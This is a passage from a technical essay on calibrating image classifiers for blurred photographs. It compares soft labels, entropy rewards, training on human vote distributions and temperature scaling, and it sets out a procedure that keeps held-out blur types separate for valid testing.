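Soft cropping also improved calibration, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 5.1% to 3.2%. Both figures are for ordinary validation photographs, so they don't show whether the network's confidence was right on photographs in which little is visible.

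#### A version for blur

The paper suggests using human experiments to find curves for other distortions. For blur, one could use the curve A(σ) fitted to people's answers in the threshold experiments, with m (the share of sharp images that people get wrong) set to zero. With the earlier example values, the original class would get a target of 0.98 at σ = 3 and 0.33 at σ = 10 on a 224-pixel image. Dividing the remainder among the other classes according to people's wrong answers would be better than dividing it equally, since people mistake a blurred cat for a dog far more often than for an aeroplane.

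This rule counts some of the uncertainty twice. Suppose many photographs look identical once blurred, and 90% of them are cats and 10% are dogs. People who always answer "cat" are right 90% of the time, so the rule gives each photograph's original class a target of 0.9. The average target for "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A network that learned these targets perfectly would be underconfident, because the correct confidence is 0.9, which is what the unsoftened labels average. Softening by rule therefore helps only to offset the overconfidence that memorisation causes. The right amount of softening is whatever makes average confidence match accuracy on blurred validation photographs.

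Human curves may also soften the labels too much, because networks trained on blur can recognise images that people can't. An alternative is to soften the labels according to a blur-trained network's accuracy on photographs it hasn't trained on. A network that hasn't trained on blur would lose accuracy partly because blurred images are unfamiliar, so the labels would soften while the subject is still clear.

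A network trained on such labels could estimate σ and output the scheduled confidence. Its average confidence might then be right at every σ, even though it gave the same confidence to a clear ship and an unrecognisable cat blurred by the same amount. Calculating the rank correlation between its entropy and people's separately at each σ would reveal this.

#### When softening stops helping

In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extended the method to rotation, contrast changes, noise and other distortions. They set the label for each distortion in several ways, including from human accuracy, where data existed, and from the accuracy of a network not trained on that distortion. They did not soften labels for blurred images, although human data on blur exist.

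Softening the labels usually helped when Siedel and colleagues trained with a single type of distortion. The benefit shrank as they added more types, and eventually softening made the results worse. With TrivialAugment, a standard recipe that applies one of 14 random transformations to each image, a network with ordinary labels scored 80.2% on CIFAR-100 and averaged 62.6% over 19 types of corruption. Labels that softened all the way to chance lowered these scores to 79.7% and 60.0%. Labels based on human accuracy made practically no difference. Siedel and colleagues think that varied distortions already prevent memorisation, and that very uncertain labels make a network less likely to learn to recognise strongly distorted images.

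Softened cropping on its own showed the same trade-off, raising accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 76.6% to 78.0% but lowering it on corrupted ones from 46.1% to 43.5%. Softening labels for blur could similarly undo some of the gains from blur training.

The main reason to soften labels for ambiguous images is to improve calibration, but Siedel and colleagues reported only accuracy. Some evidence suggests that the calibration benefit lasts longer than the accuracy benefit. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* reports that adding soft cropping to another recipe with 14 transformations reduced ECE on ImageNet from 4.1% to 2.8%, with labels softened only for the crops. For a blur test, it therefore seems reasonable to soften labels for heavy blur but not for other distortions.

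#### Rewarding entropy directly

Another way to make a network less certain is to subtract a multiple of its predictive entropy from the loss:

loss = −log p_y − λH(p)

Rewarding entropy lowers the network's loss when it spreads its probability across classes. This method needs no curve, but it makes the best prediction less confident than the true probabilities justify. If an image is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, and the entropy reward has a weight λ of 0.5, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.79. The distortion disappears only when all classes are equally likely. Rewarding entropy is therefore safest only at blur widths where even a network trained on blurred images does no better than guessing, and the classes must be equally common.

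### Training on people's votes

Using people's votes on the blurred images as training targets avoids the double counting, because the vote distribution describes the image as shown. If the votes on the smudge above matched the true odds, photographs of a cat and a dog that both blurred to that smudge would each get a target of 90% cat.

The main evidence for training on votes comes from sharp images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* describes an experiment with eight network designs. The researchers trained two copies of each design on the same 9,000 images, one with the CIFAR-10H votes and the other with ordinary labels. Since the votes cover CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the researchers trained on images from that set and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training.

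| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, votes | Cross-entropy, ordinary labels | Cross-entropy, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Related ImageNet classes | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The second row uses animals and objects from outside the usual classes, such as a zebra that counts as a horse. Cross-entropy is measured here against the single correct label, so networks trained on votes were not guaranteed to score better. Accuracy improved only slightly, and most of the improvement came from better probabilities. Networks trained on votes were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

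The researchers also took a ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on different kinds of labels. Its cross-entropy against the votes on new images was 0.57 after training on ordinary labels and 0.35 after training on votes. Giving every image in a class the same average vote distribution did less well, at 0.42, so it evidently matters which images people found hard. Single labels drawn at random from the votes matched the full distributions at 0.35, which is encouraging for blur training because inherited labels are random draws too. Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels and needs no votes, came close at 0.36.

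New votes can also correct wrong labels, which improves a network for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the two effects. The researchers selected roughly 3,000 MNIST images and 2,500 generated images from Ambiguous-MNIST, including many difficult ones, and collected about six new sets of answers for each. In each set, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

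They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the full distributions of new answers. The majority labels include any corrections but discard the uncertainty, so the difference between the last two rows of the table is the effect of the uncertainty alone. The results are for LeNet on digits that people disagreed about, measured by KL divergence from people's answers.

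| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST KL | Ambiguous-MNIST accuracy | Ambiguous-MNIST KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| New distributions | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On MNIST, the uncertainty accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement in KL divergence. On Ambiguous-MNIST, more of the improvement came from replacing the original labels, which a program had generated. People's majority answer differed from the program's label for about a third of the images. On digits that everyone agreed about, LeNet's KL divergence was nearly the same with the distributions as with majority labels, but the distributions raised its accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST and 4 points on Ambiguous-MNIST.

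The networks were small and the images were digits, so these effects may differ in size on photographs. The comparison also somewhat favours the distributions, because the test answers came from the same kind of annotators choosing from the same three options, and a network can learn their habits.

Separating the effects matters even more for blurred photographs, because relabelling can make the labels worse. If most people call a blurred dog a cat, the new majority label is wrong. An experimenter should therefore train a third network on the inherited labels, and score all three networks on new photographs against both the inherited labels and people's votes.

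Training needs fewer votes per image than testing, because errors in the labels of individual images largely cancel out over thousands of images. Six votes on each of 5,000 blurred photographs, or 30,000 votes in total, would cost $225 at the rate paid for CIFAR-10H.

### Recalibrating without retraining

Someone who has only a finished classifier can still fit a temperature to its scores. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration error rose with severity when the temperature was fitted on sharp images, so it needs to be fitted on blurred ones. The experimenter can blur a set of labelled calibration photographs, run them through the classifier and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss against the inherited labels. Calibrators designed for ambiguous images, such as those Tao and colleagues tested, can be fitted to the same data.

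A single temperature for all blur widths is a compromise between the temperatures that suit each width. Suppose a classifier with two classes always scores its top class 4 points above the other, which gives a confidence of 0.98. It is right on 98% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones. A temperature of about 1 would calibrate it on the sharp images, and 4.7 would calibrate it on the blurred ones. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, the fitted temperature is 2.4 and the classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.84. It is then underconfident by 14 percentage points on sharp images and overconfident by 14 on blurred ones.

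The proportion of blurred images in the calibration set also affects the fitted temperature, which is only 1.3 if one image in ten is blurred. The set should therefore contain about the same proportion of blurred images as the classifier will receive in use.

Fitting a separate temperature at each σ removes the compromise but requires knowing how blurred each new image is. Software can estimate this from the amount of fine detail, although a sharp photograph of a clear sky also has little fine detail. In most networks, blur brings the class scores closer together, so a single temperature usually works better than in this example.

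Recalibration changes a classifier's confidence but not its answers. In the invented example from the retraining diagnostic, a classifier trained on sharp images was right on 50% of the images at σ = 4, and one trained on blurred images was right on 85%. Recalibration would lower the first classifier's confidence to about 50%, which would match its accuracy but be much less useful than better answers.

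Temperature scaling doesn't change how a two-class classifier ranks images by uncertainty, and with more classes it changes the ranking only slightly. A classifier that labels most blurred animals as cats will still do so after scaling. Adding a separate constant to each class's score can lower the average probability of "cat" to the correct level, but it also lowers the "cat" score by the same amount for images that do show cats.

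The correction also depends on the calibration images. A temperature fitted on Gaussian blur may be wrong for motion blur or darkness, just as the one Ferdous fitted on undistorted food photographs was wrong for low light.

### Keeping the test valid after training on blur

After a classifier has trained on Gaussian blur, its score on Gaussian blur no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar images. The score still gives a bound on the Bayes error and shows whether the classifier's confidence is right on blur it was trained on. To find out whether the classifier has become robust to blur in general, the experimenter needs a type of blur that was not used in training or recalibration.

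Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training a network on defocus blur raised its accuracy by 26 points on defocus blur of radius 8, but lowered it by almost 3 points on a horizontal smear. Someone who tested only on defocus would have wrongly concluded that the network could now handle blur in general.

The blur held back for testing should be quite different from the blur used in training. After training on Gaussian blur, motion blur and glass blur are better choices than defocus, which a Gaussian can closely approximate. Some types of motion blur are also similar to each other. The network trained on camera shake scored 88.5% on horizontal smears that were not in its training data, probably because many of the random shake paths contained similar streaks.

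One can also leave some blur widths, preferably the largest, out of training and test on them. A network trained on σ = 2 and σ = 8 has seen blur similar to σ = 4, so that width is an easy test. Blur heavier than any in training is harder. When Vasiljevic and colleagues trained on sharp images and defocus of radius 4, accuracy at radius 8 rose only from 61% to 67%, while training that included radius 8 brought it to 87% or more.

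Published scores need the same scrutiny. Jang and Tong tested their networks on 19 distortions, including Gaussian blur, and they note that one of the 17 sets of images in their comparison with people was blurred. The gains on pixel noise are better evidence of general robustness than the gains on blur. Some standard training recipes also include random blur, so anyone who downloads a classifier supposedly trained only on sharp images should check how it was trained.

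The following procedure keeps training and testing apart:

1. Before any training, choose the blur types and widths to hold back. For example, train on Gaussian blur with σ from 0 to 4 pixels on 224-pixel images, and hold back σ = 8, motion blur at several angles and glass blur.
2. Divide the photographs before blurring them, so that no photograph has one version in training and another in the test.
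3. Set the strength of the held-back motion and glass blur so that people still recognise about 90% of the images. Most failures on those images will then be due to unfamiliarity.
4. Use different photographs for the human answers that set the training labels and for the votes that score the result.
5. Report accuracy and confidence separately for familiar and held-back blur.

If the experimenter keeps adjusting the training until the score on motion blur improves, motion blur has become part of the training. One type of blur should therefore stay unused until the final test.
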